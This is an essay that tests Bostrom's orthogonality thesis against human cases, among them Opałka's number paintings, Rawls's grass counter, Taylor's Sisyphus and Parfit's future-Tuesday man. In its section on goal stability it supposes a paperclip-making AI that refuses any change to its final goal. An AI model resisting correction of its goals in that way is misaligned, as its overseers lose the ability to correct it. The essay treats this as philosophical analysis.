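# What human lifelong devotion to narrow ends shows about the independence of intelligence and goals

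## The claim that intelligence and goals are independent, and where human lives enter it

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it that name in 2012 with machines in mind, but people who argue about it often turn to human cases, including people who devote their whole lives to one thing. The Franco-Polish painter Roman Opałka (1931–2011) is a clear example. In 1965 he began to paint the whole numbers in order, starting from 1, and according to Sosnowska's *The Unattainable* (2012), he made no other art from 1970 until his death. By then he had reached 5,607,249, according to Lévy Gorvy Dayan's gallery page *Roman Opalka*, an average of about 330 numbers a day for 46 years. Opałka was already a successful artist when he started,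 and he was clearly intelligent. His life may show that a capable mind can serve any end at all, or he may have found something good in the counting that other people miss.

### Bostrom's thesis and its terms

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If intelligence is plotted on one axis of a graph and final goals on the other, each point stands for a possible agent, and Bostrom claims that almost no part of the graph is empty. His examples are deliberately silly. He imagines an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

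Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very dim system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long if it can alter itself. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon read the "more or less" in Bostrom's wording as excluding paradoxical goals like the second, but not as setting ethical limits. Bostrom called the exceptions "weak" in 2012 and dropped the word in his 2014 book. The blog essay *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that, taken strictly, they rule out so many pairings of intelligence and goals that they defeat the basic point. That may be a fair criticism of the thesis as a statement about every goal, but it hardly affects the human cases, because painting numbers in order is a simple goal and involves no wish to become stupid.

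By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The definition doesn't require wise ends, so a burglar who works out when a house will be empty has this skill. Bostrom illustrates the point with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain due on a future Tuesday. He will choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still plan superbly and so be intelligent in this sense.

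A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, such as hearing a favourite song. An instrumental goal is something a person wants because it leads to something else. Bostrom's example is filling in a tax return, which people do only to stay out of trouble. A constitutive part falls between the two, because a person wants it as part of a larger end. A pianist who wants to play a sonata wants to play its slow movement because it is part of the sonata, not because it leads to the sonata. Prayer may be part of a holy life in the same way. One can often tell instrumental goals from constitutive parts by imagining a substitute. A taxpayer with another way to stay out of trouble would stop filling in the form, but a pianist has no way to play the whole sonata without its slow movement.

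Whether human devotion bears on the argument also depends on what counts as a final goal. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung suggests that one might count only basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as the final goals of human beings. Painters and monks would then have the same few final goals as everyone else, and their devotion would be irrelevant. The ordinary sense of the term, in which a person can want a friendship or a finished painting for its own sake, leaves the question open.

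### Four readings of the thesis

The word "orthogonal" has confused people. It means "at right angles" in geometry, but many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated", as in statistics, which turns a claim about which minds could exist into one about which minds are common. The literature has not always distinguished these claims. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* introduces the thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence are "independent of each other", then defends the narrower proposition that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis as "no intrinsic relationship", which could mean either claim, and explains that an intelligent system is not guaranteed to have any particular goal. It is easy to defend the weaker claim when challenged and then go back to using the stronger one. Human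 lives bear on the various claims differently, so this section considers four of them separately.

The weakest version is the **possibility claim**, which says that for nearly any goal *G* and nearly any level of intelligence *n*, there is a possible agent that has intelligence *n* and wants *G* for its own sake. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, explains that the claim is only that "there exists at least one possible agent" of the right kind, and that it implies nothing about every design. A single devotee can therefore support it. If Opałka was intelligent and painting the numbers was his final goal, then that pairing is possible, whatever later surveys of other painters find. But he shows this for only one pairing. Extending the conclusion to "more or less any goal" takes either a great many other cases or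 an argument that the goal's content made no difference. A goal that no human being has ever held would not refute the claim, since Bostrom thinks of human minds as a tight cluster in a much larger space of possible minds.

In Arbital's stronger version of the claim, a strange goal makes an agent no harder to build or run, beyond the difficulty of achieving the goal itself. The entry supports this with a thought experiment. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would remember to eat while they did it. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it should be able to answer them at least as well. According to Arbital, the claim would be false if such an agent needed "defects of reflectivity", some blind spot that kept it from noticing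 how pointless paperclips are.

People can have blind spots too, so the useful evidence comes from comparing someone who does a task out of devotion with someone equally able who does it for wages. If a devoted copyist of manuscripts manages ink, time and money as shrewdly as a hired one, the claim that intelligence and goals are independent gains some support. It loses some if devotees can keep going only by avoiding certain questions. In the comments under the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis would be true if a paperclip-maker could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any rival with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed that 95% was not enough and that the gap should shrink towards nothing as systems grow more sophisticated. Comparing copyists cannot settle the matter, because nobody can measure a person's efficiency to within 5%.

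Francis Heylighen, who works on evolution and cybernetics in Brussels, raises a different objection to the no-extra-difficulty claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that values allow a mind to pick out the relevant facts, and that without them it would face more possible outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate. On this account, an intelligence that valued only paperclips would not manage to make any. Human devotees are poor evidence against Heylighen, because none of them has only one value. Opałka had hunger, taste, ambition and a mother tongue as well as his numbers, and any of these could have been guiding his attention.

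The **no-correlation claim** is that, among minds that actually exist, an agent's intelligence is a poor guide to what it wants. Individual cases are almost no help in testing this. If, to use invented figures, one clever person in 10,000 and one dull person in 100 devoted their lives to counting, the clever counters would show that the pairing is possible, but dull people would be 100 times as likely to have that goal, so intelligence and goals would still be related. Testing the claim requires comparing people of varying ability in a sample that wasn't chosen for its oddity. Armstrong opens with a list of eminent scientists whose morals ranged from humanitarian to murderous, and says only that it "hints" at independence. That wording is about as strong as the list supports, since he picked the names himself and compares them with nobody less gifted.

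Dung draws the same distinction from the other direction, observing that the thesis as Bostrom words it is compatible with a superintelligence (a machine far beyond human ability) very probably having good goals. Bostrom goes further in one place, writing that a superintelligence that cared only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That claim about likelihood needs its own support, which the picture of the two axes does not provide.

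The last claim, the **stability claim**, is that an agent can grow more intelligent, or think harder about its life, and keep the same final goal. Armstrong sets this question aside, saying he will not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely in "any dynamical sense". Arbital argues for stability with a story about Gandhi, who does not want anyone murdered. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill, he would refuse it, because he can foresee the murders and opposes them now. An intelligent paperclip-maker would refuse a pill for compassion for the same reason. Bostrom gives a similar argument but concedes that people often let their final goals drift. For example, a person who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

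On this reading, at least one opponent of the thesis already accepts human lives as evidence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, grants that weird minds are possible but denies that a thin, arbitrary goal would survive open-ended reflection. The essay lists findings that would count strongly against its position, including evidence that reflection does not usually unsettle parochial goals "in humans or AIs".

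Such evidence requires following people over time, including those who gave up. Someone who interviews the old monks in a monastery meets only those who stayed. A person's goal can also change while the activity stays the same. Sosnowska writes that Opałka did not fully grasp the sense of his project when he began and came to understand it slowly through the work, so he may not have had the same goal for all 46 years he spent painting numbers. Adults learn and reflect a great deal but seldom become much more intelligent, so their lives are better evidence of whether goals survive reflection than of whether they survive a large gain in ability.

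### Narrow ends, arbitrary ends and devotees

An end is narrow if a single kind of activity or object satisfies it and it crowds out most other pursuits. A devotee, in this report, is a person who organises most of a life around one narrow end. This definition excludes some apparent devotees, such as William Shanks, a Victorian in County Durham who is probably the closest human counterpart to Bostrom's pi machine. According to MacTutor's biography *William Shanks*, he would calculate new digits of pi all morning and check them all afternoon. In 1873 he published 707 decimal places, of which the first 527 were correct. But Shanks did not organise most of his life around pi. He did this work in his leisure hours, had a wife and a household, and also published a table of primes and calculated logarithms to 137 places.

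An end is arbitrary if the agent can point to nothing good about it beyond wanting it. A reason the agent can point to counts even if it persuades no one else. For example, a woman who copies out scripture because she believes God asked her to has a reason, so her end is not arbitrary, even if there is no God.

Ends can be narrow without being final or arbitrary, and this matters because people in the debate tend to treat all three as one property. A surgeon who spends forty years repairing one valve of the heart has a very narrow end, yet she can easily say what is good about it. A monk's rule may govern almost every hour of his day, but if he keeps it for the sake of God, either as a path to a holy life or as part of one, the rule is not his final end. Parfit's man who is indifferent to what he will feel on future Tuesdays shows that a person's concerns can also be arbitrary without being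 narrow. His indifference is what Parfit calls a "bare fact", but he wants the same broad range of pleasures as anybody else.

Bostrom stipulates that his sand-counter's goal is narrow, final and arbitrary. A human devotee's goal would have to be all three to match it, and being narrow is not enough. Monks and nuns fit especially badly, because Bostrom includes spiritual contemplation and the renunciation of material gain among the values that people usually associate with wisdom and that nobody should assume a superintelligence would share. Monasteries are therefore poor evidence that intelligent people can want anything, since many would call what monks and nuns want wise. Opałka looks like a closer match because he painted integers, which resembles counting grains of sand. But Sosnowska reports that before he began, he asked himself whether one more picture would make his life more meaningful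 and so give something to others, which suggests that he was not indifferent to reasons.

There are three views of lives devoted to a narrow end. On the first, they show that a capable mind can serve almost any end. Armstrong relies on something like this when he argues from the variety of human motives to the variety of goals that a machine could have. Defenders of the guise of the good, the doctrine that people can want only what they see as good in some respect, reply that no devotee's end seems arbitrary to the devotee, however odd it looks to others. Others hold that greater intelligence changes what one wants. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* summarises with approval one version of this view, Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", according to which agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

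## The view that devotees show a capable mind can serve almost any end

This view goes back at least to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can discover facts and trace consequences but cannot, by itself, make anyone want anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Hume and other "sentimentalists" such as Adam Smith held that reason finds the means to a person's ends but cannot determine which ends are worth pursuing. On Hume's account, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger has not reasoned badly, even though his desires are monstrous.

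Hume allowed that people call some desires unreasonable, but he traced the fault to a false belief, either that the thing they want exists or that their chosen means will produce it. That suggests a rough test for a devotee. Suppose a woman counts pebbles all day because she thinks the sun will not rise otherwise. Learning some astronomy ought to stop her, or at least give her doubts. If she just wants to count pebbles, nothing she could learn would show that her desire is unreasonable.

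Immanuel Kant and his followers think that reason also rules out some ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christine Korsgaard argues that people cannot coherently value anything without valuing humanity in themselves and others, so a Mafioso fails as a rational agent. Even if she is right, the Mafioso may still be an excellent planner. Her argument is also stronger against cruel ends than pointless ones, since a person can count pebbles without wronging anybody. The dispute is still open. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Michael Smith withdraws his earlier account of how reasoned criticism could apply to the things people want for their own sake, and tries to base a better one on the nature of agency.

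### Armstrong's argument from human variety

Armstrong likens the orthogonality thesis to Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but he makes it narrower by applying it to intelligence and final goals instead. This lets him avoid the dispute between Hume and Kant. In an early draft, he argues against the instinct that a smart enough AI would "figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

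His list of scientists includes J. Robert Oppenheimer on the political left and John von Neumann on the right, the humane Charles Darwin, the vindictive Isaac Newton, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological-warfare unit in the Second World War. These men are good evidence that highly intelligent people can have very different morals, but poor evidence that such people can pursue an end that has no reasons to support it. Even Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician on the list who killed people with parcel bombs, wrote a manifesto of some 35,000 words to explain why.

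Armstrong's second list illustrates the general range of human motives with saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists, "instinctive accountants" and people who eat parts of themselves. He says biographies of the famous understate this range, because a society lets only some kinds of people become prominent. He concludes that engineers who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal, however bizarre, "as long as there is a single human who ever had it".

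Armstrong then tries to widen the range of possible final goals further. People have many more instrumental goals than final ones. They walk dogs, assemble cars and bomb villages because someone pays or threatens them. A person with a gun to his head might do almost anything, and the gun does not make him less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building the gunman and the victim into one machine, so that one part punishes the other for neglecting the goal. He thinks that a threatened part anything like a human being would soon adopt the goal as its own, and the gunman could then be removed. If people do this, the range of possible final goals is about as wide as the range of jobs. His evidence is Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages come to side with their captors. This evidence is thin, because a hostage may side with a bank robber without wanting banks robbed for its own sake.

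### The argument in six steps

The following version of Armstrong's argument numbers the premises and rests the case on devotees in particular, though his own does neither.

1. Some people pursue a narrow end for most of their lives.
2. They want that end for its own sake.
3. The end is arbitrary: they can point to nothing good about it beyond wanting it.
4. Their intelligence is intact.
5. So human-level intelligence does not exclude arbitrary final ends.
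6. Whatever a human being can want, someone could build a machine to want.

If all six are true, someone could build a machine with human-level intelligence and an arbitrary final end. Step 5 follows only if the first four are true of the same person. It would be easy to mistakenly combine a Carthusian monk's lifelong persistence, von Neumann's intelligence and a string hoarder's arbitrary goal into a person who never existed. Armstrong's second list makes this mistake more likely because it groups the saint, who has reasons, with people whose reasons nobody has asked about.

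Each step needs different evidence. Monastery registers, diaries and dated canvases can show that someone kept at a single activity for decades, which is the easiest step to establish. To find out whether the person wanted the activity for its own sake, one has to see whether they continue once they can get its other benefits, such as calm, money, fame or company, some other way. For example, a collector who sells his collection as soon as he inherits a fortune was collecting for the money.

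Letters and interviews can help show whether the end is arbitrary, although the reason someone gives at seventy may not be the one they had at twenty. Hume's test is better when people have actually lost the belief that supposedly justified their way of life, because we can see what they did afterward. The best evidence of intelligence is competence at something unrelated to the devotion, together with an ability to discuss objections to the devotion without evasion. No study of human beings can test step 6, which Armstrong defends partly by supposing that a digital copy of someone's brain would want what that person wants.

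Arbitrariness is the hardest of these to establish, but a defender of the argument can fall back on a weaker claim that does not require devotees to regard their own work as pointless. Imagine two equally able and well-informed scholars, one of whom has spent her life copying scripture while the other sees no value in it. If neither has made a factual mistake, then intelligence has not led them to the same end, which is awkward for anyone who expects intelligent minds to agree about what is worth doing. But this shows only that intelligent people can disagree about what is good. It does not show that an intelligent person can pursue something in which she herself sees no good, as Bostrom's sand-counter is supposed to do.

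### The man who counts blades of grass

Philosophers have also invented people who meet the conditions by definition. The best known is in section 65 of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in geometrically shaped areas such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and has unusual skills, and he supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee.

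Rawls uses the grass counter to test his definition of a person's good, which is whatever a rational plan of life would secure for that person. A rational plan is roughly the one they would choose after careful thought and with the relevant facts. Rawls also believes in the Aristotelian Principle, which says that people tend to prefer activities that use more of their abilities in more complex ways. For example, a cook who has mastered omelettes wants to try a soufflé. The grass counter is an exception to the principle, because he can do serious mathematics but would rather count blades of grass. Rawls decides that his definition still holds. If the man's nature is to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then counting grass is his good. Rawls accepts this even though he writes elsewhere in the book that subordinating all one's aims to a single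 end strikes us as mad.

The case separates intelligence from ends especially well. The man uses his mathematics to pay for his counting, much as a paperclip-maker would use engineering to get wire. He is good enough at it that people hire him, so a lack of ability cannot explain his way of life. He also meets the requirement that the end be narrow.

It is less clear that the grass-counter's end is arbitrary, because Rawls says he enjoys counting. If asked what was good about it, he could say that it gives him great pleasure and nothing else does. By the definition used here that is a reason, and it would be a reason for anyone with his tastes. Counting may not even be his final end. If he wants only the pleasure, a drug that produced the same pleasure without any grass should suit him just as well. For his final end to be arbitrary, the story would have to change so that he refused the drug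 and kept counting on days when it bored him. Rawls did not need to say which kind of man he meant, because his definition of a person's good gives the same result for both.

### Sisyphus with a desire to roll stones

Richard Taylor, in "The Meaning of Life", a chapter of his 1970 book *Good and Evil*, goes further and considers an activity with no point at all. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and it rolls back down each time. Taylor says this is a picture of a meaningless life because nothing comes of the labour, not because the stone is heavy. It would be just as meaningless with a pebble. If the stones stayed at the top and went into a beautiful temple, the labour would have a point.

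Taylor then imagines that the gods, out of perverse mercy, put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him want to roll stones. This becomes his only desire, and he has eternity to satisfy it. Nothing else changes. The stone still rolls back and no temple rises, but Sisyphus now feels as though he has entered heaven. Taylor says Sisyphus came to embrace his fate through "the potency of a new substance in his veins", not through any argument.

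Taylor at first treats this as a poor imitation of a meaningful life, but he later changes his mind. If Sisyphus finished a temple, he would spend eternity looking at it with nothing left to do, which Taylor thinks would be a hell of boredom. The implanted desire gives him something better. Taylor finds the same pattern in birds that cross the globe every year so that their young can do it again, and in people who raise children to raise children. He says the doing itself is what matters to all of them, and they do it because it is in them to do it.

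Taken at face value, Taylor's view makes everyone's ends arbitrary, because they all rest on a will that reason did not supply. A devotee is then an ordinary person with an unusual object, and has no special place in the argument. A man who wants to bring up a family would be the same kind of evidence as one who counts grass. Taylor reaches this view by applying a demanding standard, that activities should culminate in something more or less lasting. A dinner with friends fails that standard, yet people can say plenty about what is good in it, so an activity without lasting results need not be arbitrary in the sense that matters here.

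The story is also ambiguous about whether Sisyphus wants to roll stones for its own sake. Taylor calls the desire an obsession, which rolling a stone relieves only for a moment before Sisyphus grows restless again. A man who washes his hands forty times a day may feel the same way and hate the washing. If Sisyphus rolls stones to quiet the restlessness, he should accept a cure for it, but if rolling stones is his final goal, he should refuse the cure for the same reason Gandhi refuses the murder pill. The remark about heaven suggests that he would refuse. The story also shows little about his intelligence, since pushing a rock uphill takes little planning.

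Taylor does illustrate how a desire can come from outside, with no reason behind it, and still be wholly the person's own afterwards. Armstrong imagines a similar operation on a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in poor countries, replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe" and leaving the rest of the mind alone. He chooses a worker who never meets the people he helps and does not want to, presumably because such a person's goal is already abstract. Changing a village doctor's goal would also mean dealing with friendships, memories and a sense of shame. Armstrong admits that this operation is more speculative than the rest of his argument, and nobody knows whether a human mind could undergo it without losing intelligence.

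### Future Tuesdays and coherent eccentrics

The man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit deliberately gives him no false beliefs. The man knows that agony on a Tuesday will hurt as much as on any other day, that he will be the one who feels it, and that the days of the week are only a convention. Hume's kind of criticism therefore does not apply to him. He also doesn't enjoy his indifference, so he cannot defend it by appealing to enjoyment, as the grass counter might defend his counting.

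In a 1995 interview, Parfit nevertheless called the attitude "quite irrational" and compared it to the common bias towards the near, though he considered it "more obviously arbitrary". The comparison helps those who disagree with him, because many clever people put off the dentist while knowing that the delay will mean more pain. If that is a milder case of the same thing, capable minds already have some concerns they cannot justify. But the comparison does not show that anyone could build a life on such a concern, since the Tuesday man's other concerns are ordinary.

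*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses the man's case to argue against Bostrom. It claims that if the man became fully rational, he would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and he would start to care about all his days equally. It predicts something similar for a mind millions of times smarter than von Neumann. But as Bostrom pointed out, the man could still plan superbly, so the essay needs a further argument that people who get better at planning also get better at noticing which of their concerns make no sense.

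The philosopher Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends an imagined man who does not care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. Her wider theory is Humean constructivism. As Mitchell (2023) explains it in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the theory holds that a person's reasons come from what that person already values, together with the relevant facts. On this view, people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not by any standard independent of what people value. Street's "ideally coherent eccentrics" are imaginary people who make no such mistakes and still value something outlandish. If her theory is right, they have good reason to pursue it.

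Some of these eccentrics are horrible. Mitchell considers a fully informed, coherent and imaginative man whose values give him moral reason to creep up on people at night and slash them to death, although Mitchell thinks the theory can answer the objection. Street discusses an ideal Caligula. According to a reader's comment on exapologist's blog (2013), she advises setting aside intuitions about the phrase "moral reason" in such cases, since what a person has most reason to do overall may be something else. Her advice also makes sense here, because horror at what Caligula wants is no evidence that he plans badly.

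Street distinguishes two versions of the Tuesday man. In the first, his preferences flip at midnight. On Monday he cheerfully arranges an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he wakes up desperate to cancel it. This makes him more like two people fighting over one body than a single coherent eccentric. In the second, he stays indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that a strange evolutionary history has given him regular psychological cycles. During the part of the cycle that happens to fall on Tuesdays, he feels pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be while walking on hot coals. With these details filled in, he no longer seems irrational.

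The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy does not have the attitude Parfit described. Suppose someone locks Indy in a dungeon where he cannot tell what day it is. One morning he notices that pain no longer bothers him, and he concludes from this that it must be Tuesday. He cares about whether he will suffer, which is an ordinary concern, and knowing the day only helps him predict whether he will.

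Chappell proposes a choice that would separate the two attitudes. Indy chooses between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by an experience machine. If necessary, the machine makes him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the suffering. If he picks Wednesday, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he is truly indifferent, and in Chappell's view he looks as irrational as Parfit said he was.

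Chappell seems right about Indy, but his argument doesn't challenge the possibility claim. He says that a man who picked Tuesday would be irrational, not that he would be stupid or could not exist. The exchange is more of a warning about arbitrariness. Street made the eccentric intelligible by describing his inner life in detail, and those details included a good reason for what he did. Something similar may happen whenever an outsider comes to understand a strange way of life. If a biographer convincingly explains why a woman spent fifty years copying one book, the explanation will probably include something she saw in it. A biographer who finds no such reason may not have looked hard enough.

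### Why imagined eccentrics do not show that real ones exist

In each of these stories the author decides what the person wants. Rawls can write that the man's nature is to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, but someone who came across a man kneeling in a park with a notebook could not know that. Rawls acknowledges this, saying that we would be surprised to meet such a person and would try out other hypotheses. Perhaps the man acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. To a passer-by, he would look the same as a man who counts grass for its own sake. One could test which he is by offering him a quiet room with no lawn and seeing whether he takes it.

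People can also imagine things that are impossible. They can picture a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, even though Euclid proved that there isn't one. A story can seem coherent because it leaves out the part that would cause trouble, which in the grass counter's case is his childhood. Difficult mathematics takes years to learn, and Rawls himself thinks that people put up with the strain of learning because they enjoy their growing skill and expect to enjoy it more. A boy whose only pleasure was counting grass would not have had that encouragement. He might have worked out at the age of eight that learning algebra would one day earn him the money to keep counting grass, but that would take a lot of foresight for a child who has not yet been educated.

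It is more plausible that he once enjoyed mathematics and other things, then lost interest in everything except the grass. His case would still show that intelligence can survive when a person's ends shrink to one, but not that it could have developed in someone who never had any others. Armstrong makes a similar point about the wish to be much less efficient, a goal he leaves out of his thesis. He says it is hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become intelligent. Taylor's example avoids this difficulty because the gods alter a man who is already an adult.

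Real devotees close this gap, because whatever has happened is possible. A single well-documented person who met the first four conditions would show, without any appeal to imagination, that a human can combine intelligence with an arbitrary final end. A long search that found no such person would be weaker evidence against the view, since the obstacle might lie in how humans grow up rather than in intelligence itself.

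Armstrong's argument also starts from real people. Its first stage covers goals that some human has actually had, and he then extends it to other goals with devices such as the gunman machine and the operation on the charity worker. People indisputably do many different things, but it is harder to establish what they want for its own sake. The conceptual artists on his list illustrate the difficulty, since Opałka, for one, seems to have had reasons for painting his numbers. If many of the people Armstrong names were really after love, relief, esteem or God, then human final goals vary much less than human behaviour, and more of his case has to rest on those devices.

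## The view that people devote themselves only to what they see as good

Defenders of the guise of the good would expect Armstrong's list to shrink in this way. As Tenenbaum (2013) explains in *Guise of the Good*, the doctrine usually holds that people see whatever they desire or pursue as good. Their view of what is good can be false or wicked. A man who poisons his business partner may see it as good that he will own the whole firm. Kant already called the doctrine an old formula. If the doctrine is true, the claim that devotees have arbitrary ends is false for all of them, and we can know this without interviewing them.

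### The saucer of mud and the radios

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) invited anyone who thinks people can want just anything to walk up to somebody and say, "I want a saucer of mud." The other person will probably ask what for, and the speaker must reply that he just wants it, for no purpose. A patient listener would then look for something desirable about the mud. The want would make sense if the mud were a symbol, or felt delightful, or gave the speaker something to call his own. If the speaker rejects all such explanations, Anscombe says, the listener will start to think he is a "babbling loon".

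Calling the mud good is not enough to explain why he wants it. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), Anscombe also requires that the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", though he may be wrong to think that the mud has it. If he believes that mud cures arthritis, he is wrong about mud but right that health is good, so his want makes sense. If he says that having a saucer of mud is good in itself, his listener still does not understand why he wants it. Yao (2019) points out in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* that adding another step does not help either. If a man wants a twig of mountain ash so that he can lean it against his house, it is still unclear why he wants to lean it there.

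Anscombe makes the same demand of actions. Someone who hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully over the roof and gives no particular reason is as baffling as the man with the mud. Yet she allows that people doodle for no reason. The difference may be one of effort, since doodling takes almost none and moving the books takes an afternoon. If so, someone who devotes a whole life to one thing has the most to explain.

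Warren Quinn's "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) adds the example of a man who turns on radios. As Lenman (2005) describes the case in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, the man wants only to turn the radios on. He does not want to listen to anything, and he doesn't mind if they are not tuned to a station. Quinn thinks the man has no reason to turn them on, because he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn uses the case to attack the idea that wanting to do something is enough to give a person some reason to do it, which would imply that this man has a reason to switch on every radio he passes.

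The radio man resembles Bostrom's sand-counter more closely than the grass counter does, because Quinn gives him no pleasure in what he does. But that also makes him hard to recognise as a person. If a silent radio pained him or a humming one pleased him, he would have a small reason to turn radios on. Without either feeling, his behaviour looks more like a reflex than devotion. A devotee has to buy materials, turn down invitations and start again after an illness, which people do not do by reflex.

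### From intelligible wants to devotees

Applied to devotees, the argument runs as follows.

1. A want is intelligible only if the person sees something good in its object.
2. What devotees want is intelligible.
3. If a person sees something good in an end, the end is not arbitrary.
4. So devotees' ends are not arbitrary.

The second premise has a good deal in its favour. Yao proposes that finding someone's desire intelligible means being able to respond to him as one person responds to another, for example with admiration or resentment. People stop responding this way to the man who wants mud for no purpose, and instead manage him, study him or keep their distance. Devotees usually get the ordinary responses. Visitors admire them, and their families resent the hours they spend. Yao mentions the man who built the "Cathedral of Junk" in Austin, Texas, who is certainly unusual but whose purposes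 other people can understand.

This test may be too easy to pass. Yao thinks that we can assess the man with the green books in the ordinary way once we learn that he is making conceptual art, and the same would go for Opałka. But calling it art only classifies what he is doing, without explaining what is good about it, and someone with a bare urge to put books on roofs could learn to call it art.

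Lenman's deeper objection is that "intelligible" can mean either that we understand what someone wants or that we understand why he wants it. A man who says "I want a fish" wants to eat one if he is in a restaurant and to catch one if he is on a riverbank with a rod. Listeners supply the missing verb from what they know of human life. They can't do this when a man says he wants a saucer of mud, so they don't know what he is after. If he explains that he wants someone to bring him the saucer and place it in his hands, they know exactly what he wants and can therefore tell that he is weird. But they still have no idea why he wants it, just as they would be baffled by a passenger who wanted the most uncomfortable seat on the plane.

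The argument works only if "intelligible" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both obvious. If a want is intelligible whenever other people can tell what it is, then devotees' wants are intelligible, but so is the wish for mud, and the first premise is false. If other people must also be able to see why anyone would want the thing, the first premise is plausible, but the second becomes a factual claim about each devotee. Yao replies to Lenman that spelling out what the man wants does not make him any more intelligible in the sense that matters. That seems right, but it means that someone has to interview devotees to find out whether the second premise is true.

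Interviews may also fail to show what good a devotee sees in his end. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that people often fail to recognise what they really care about. A devotee who says "I just do it" may see a good that he cannot name, and a more articulate devotee may name one that has little to do with his motive. An end counts as arbitrary when the agent can point to nothing good about it, so the third premise assumes, often wrongly, that people can point to any good they see.

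### Whether seeing something as good is more than wanting it

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the typical agent in the philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he thinks it desirable. He wants to allow for agents who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk".

Velleman's argument uses Donald Davidson's example of a cook who adds sage to a stew. Davidson thought that the natural way to express the cook's desire was as a judgement that improving the taste of the stew is desirable. Together with the belief that sage will improve the taste, this judgement supports adding the sage. But young children want things long before they have the idea that something is worth wanting. Velleman suggests that adults teach them that idea by disciplining desires the children already have.

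A defender can fall back on the weaker claim that wanting something is just regarding it *as* good, as believing something is regarding it as true, and need not involve a judgement that contains the word "good". Velleman replies that "as good" then means only "to be brought about". People adjust their beliefs to fit the world, whereas to want something is to treat it as a pattern for the world to fit. That is true of every desire, so it involves no judgement of value. The radio man regards the radios' being on as something to be brought about, and a paperclip-maker would regard paperclips in the same way. On this reading, the guise of the good is true of devotees, but we learn nothing about them from it.

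Some defenders nevertheless treat the doctrine as purely formal, a description of the structure of human action that sets no limit on what people can see as good. Examples cannot refute this version, since anyone who pursues something counts as seeing good in it. Yao objects that these defenders can no longer explain why the man with the mud is baffling, because he meets the formal requirement as well as anybody. To explain that, they must restrict the goods to things a human being could plausibly take to be good. But then the doctrine might be false, and she thinks it is. In her view, human desire is limited to what human beings naturally find attractive, which includes many things they do not regard as good. A driver may slow down to stare at a crash, for example, without seeing anything good in staring. If she is right, a devotee's end must be something that can attract a human being,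 but the devotee need not see any good in it.

Kieran Setiya also rejects the guise of the good. Yao discusses his response to Thomas Nagel's example of a person who puts a coin into a pencil sharpener to get a drink from a nearby vending machine. Setiya thinks that we could understand this as an action if we learned how conditioning produced the habit, and that such cases are rare but possible. Yao answers that the conditioning makes the person look even more like a mechanism. Both may be right, because the history explains why the person does it without showing that he sees anything good in it. A planner could have a final goal with that kind of history.

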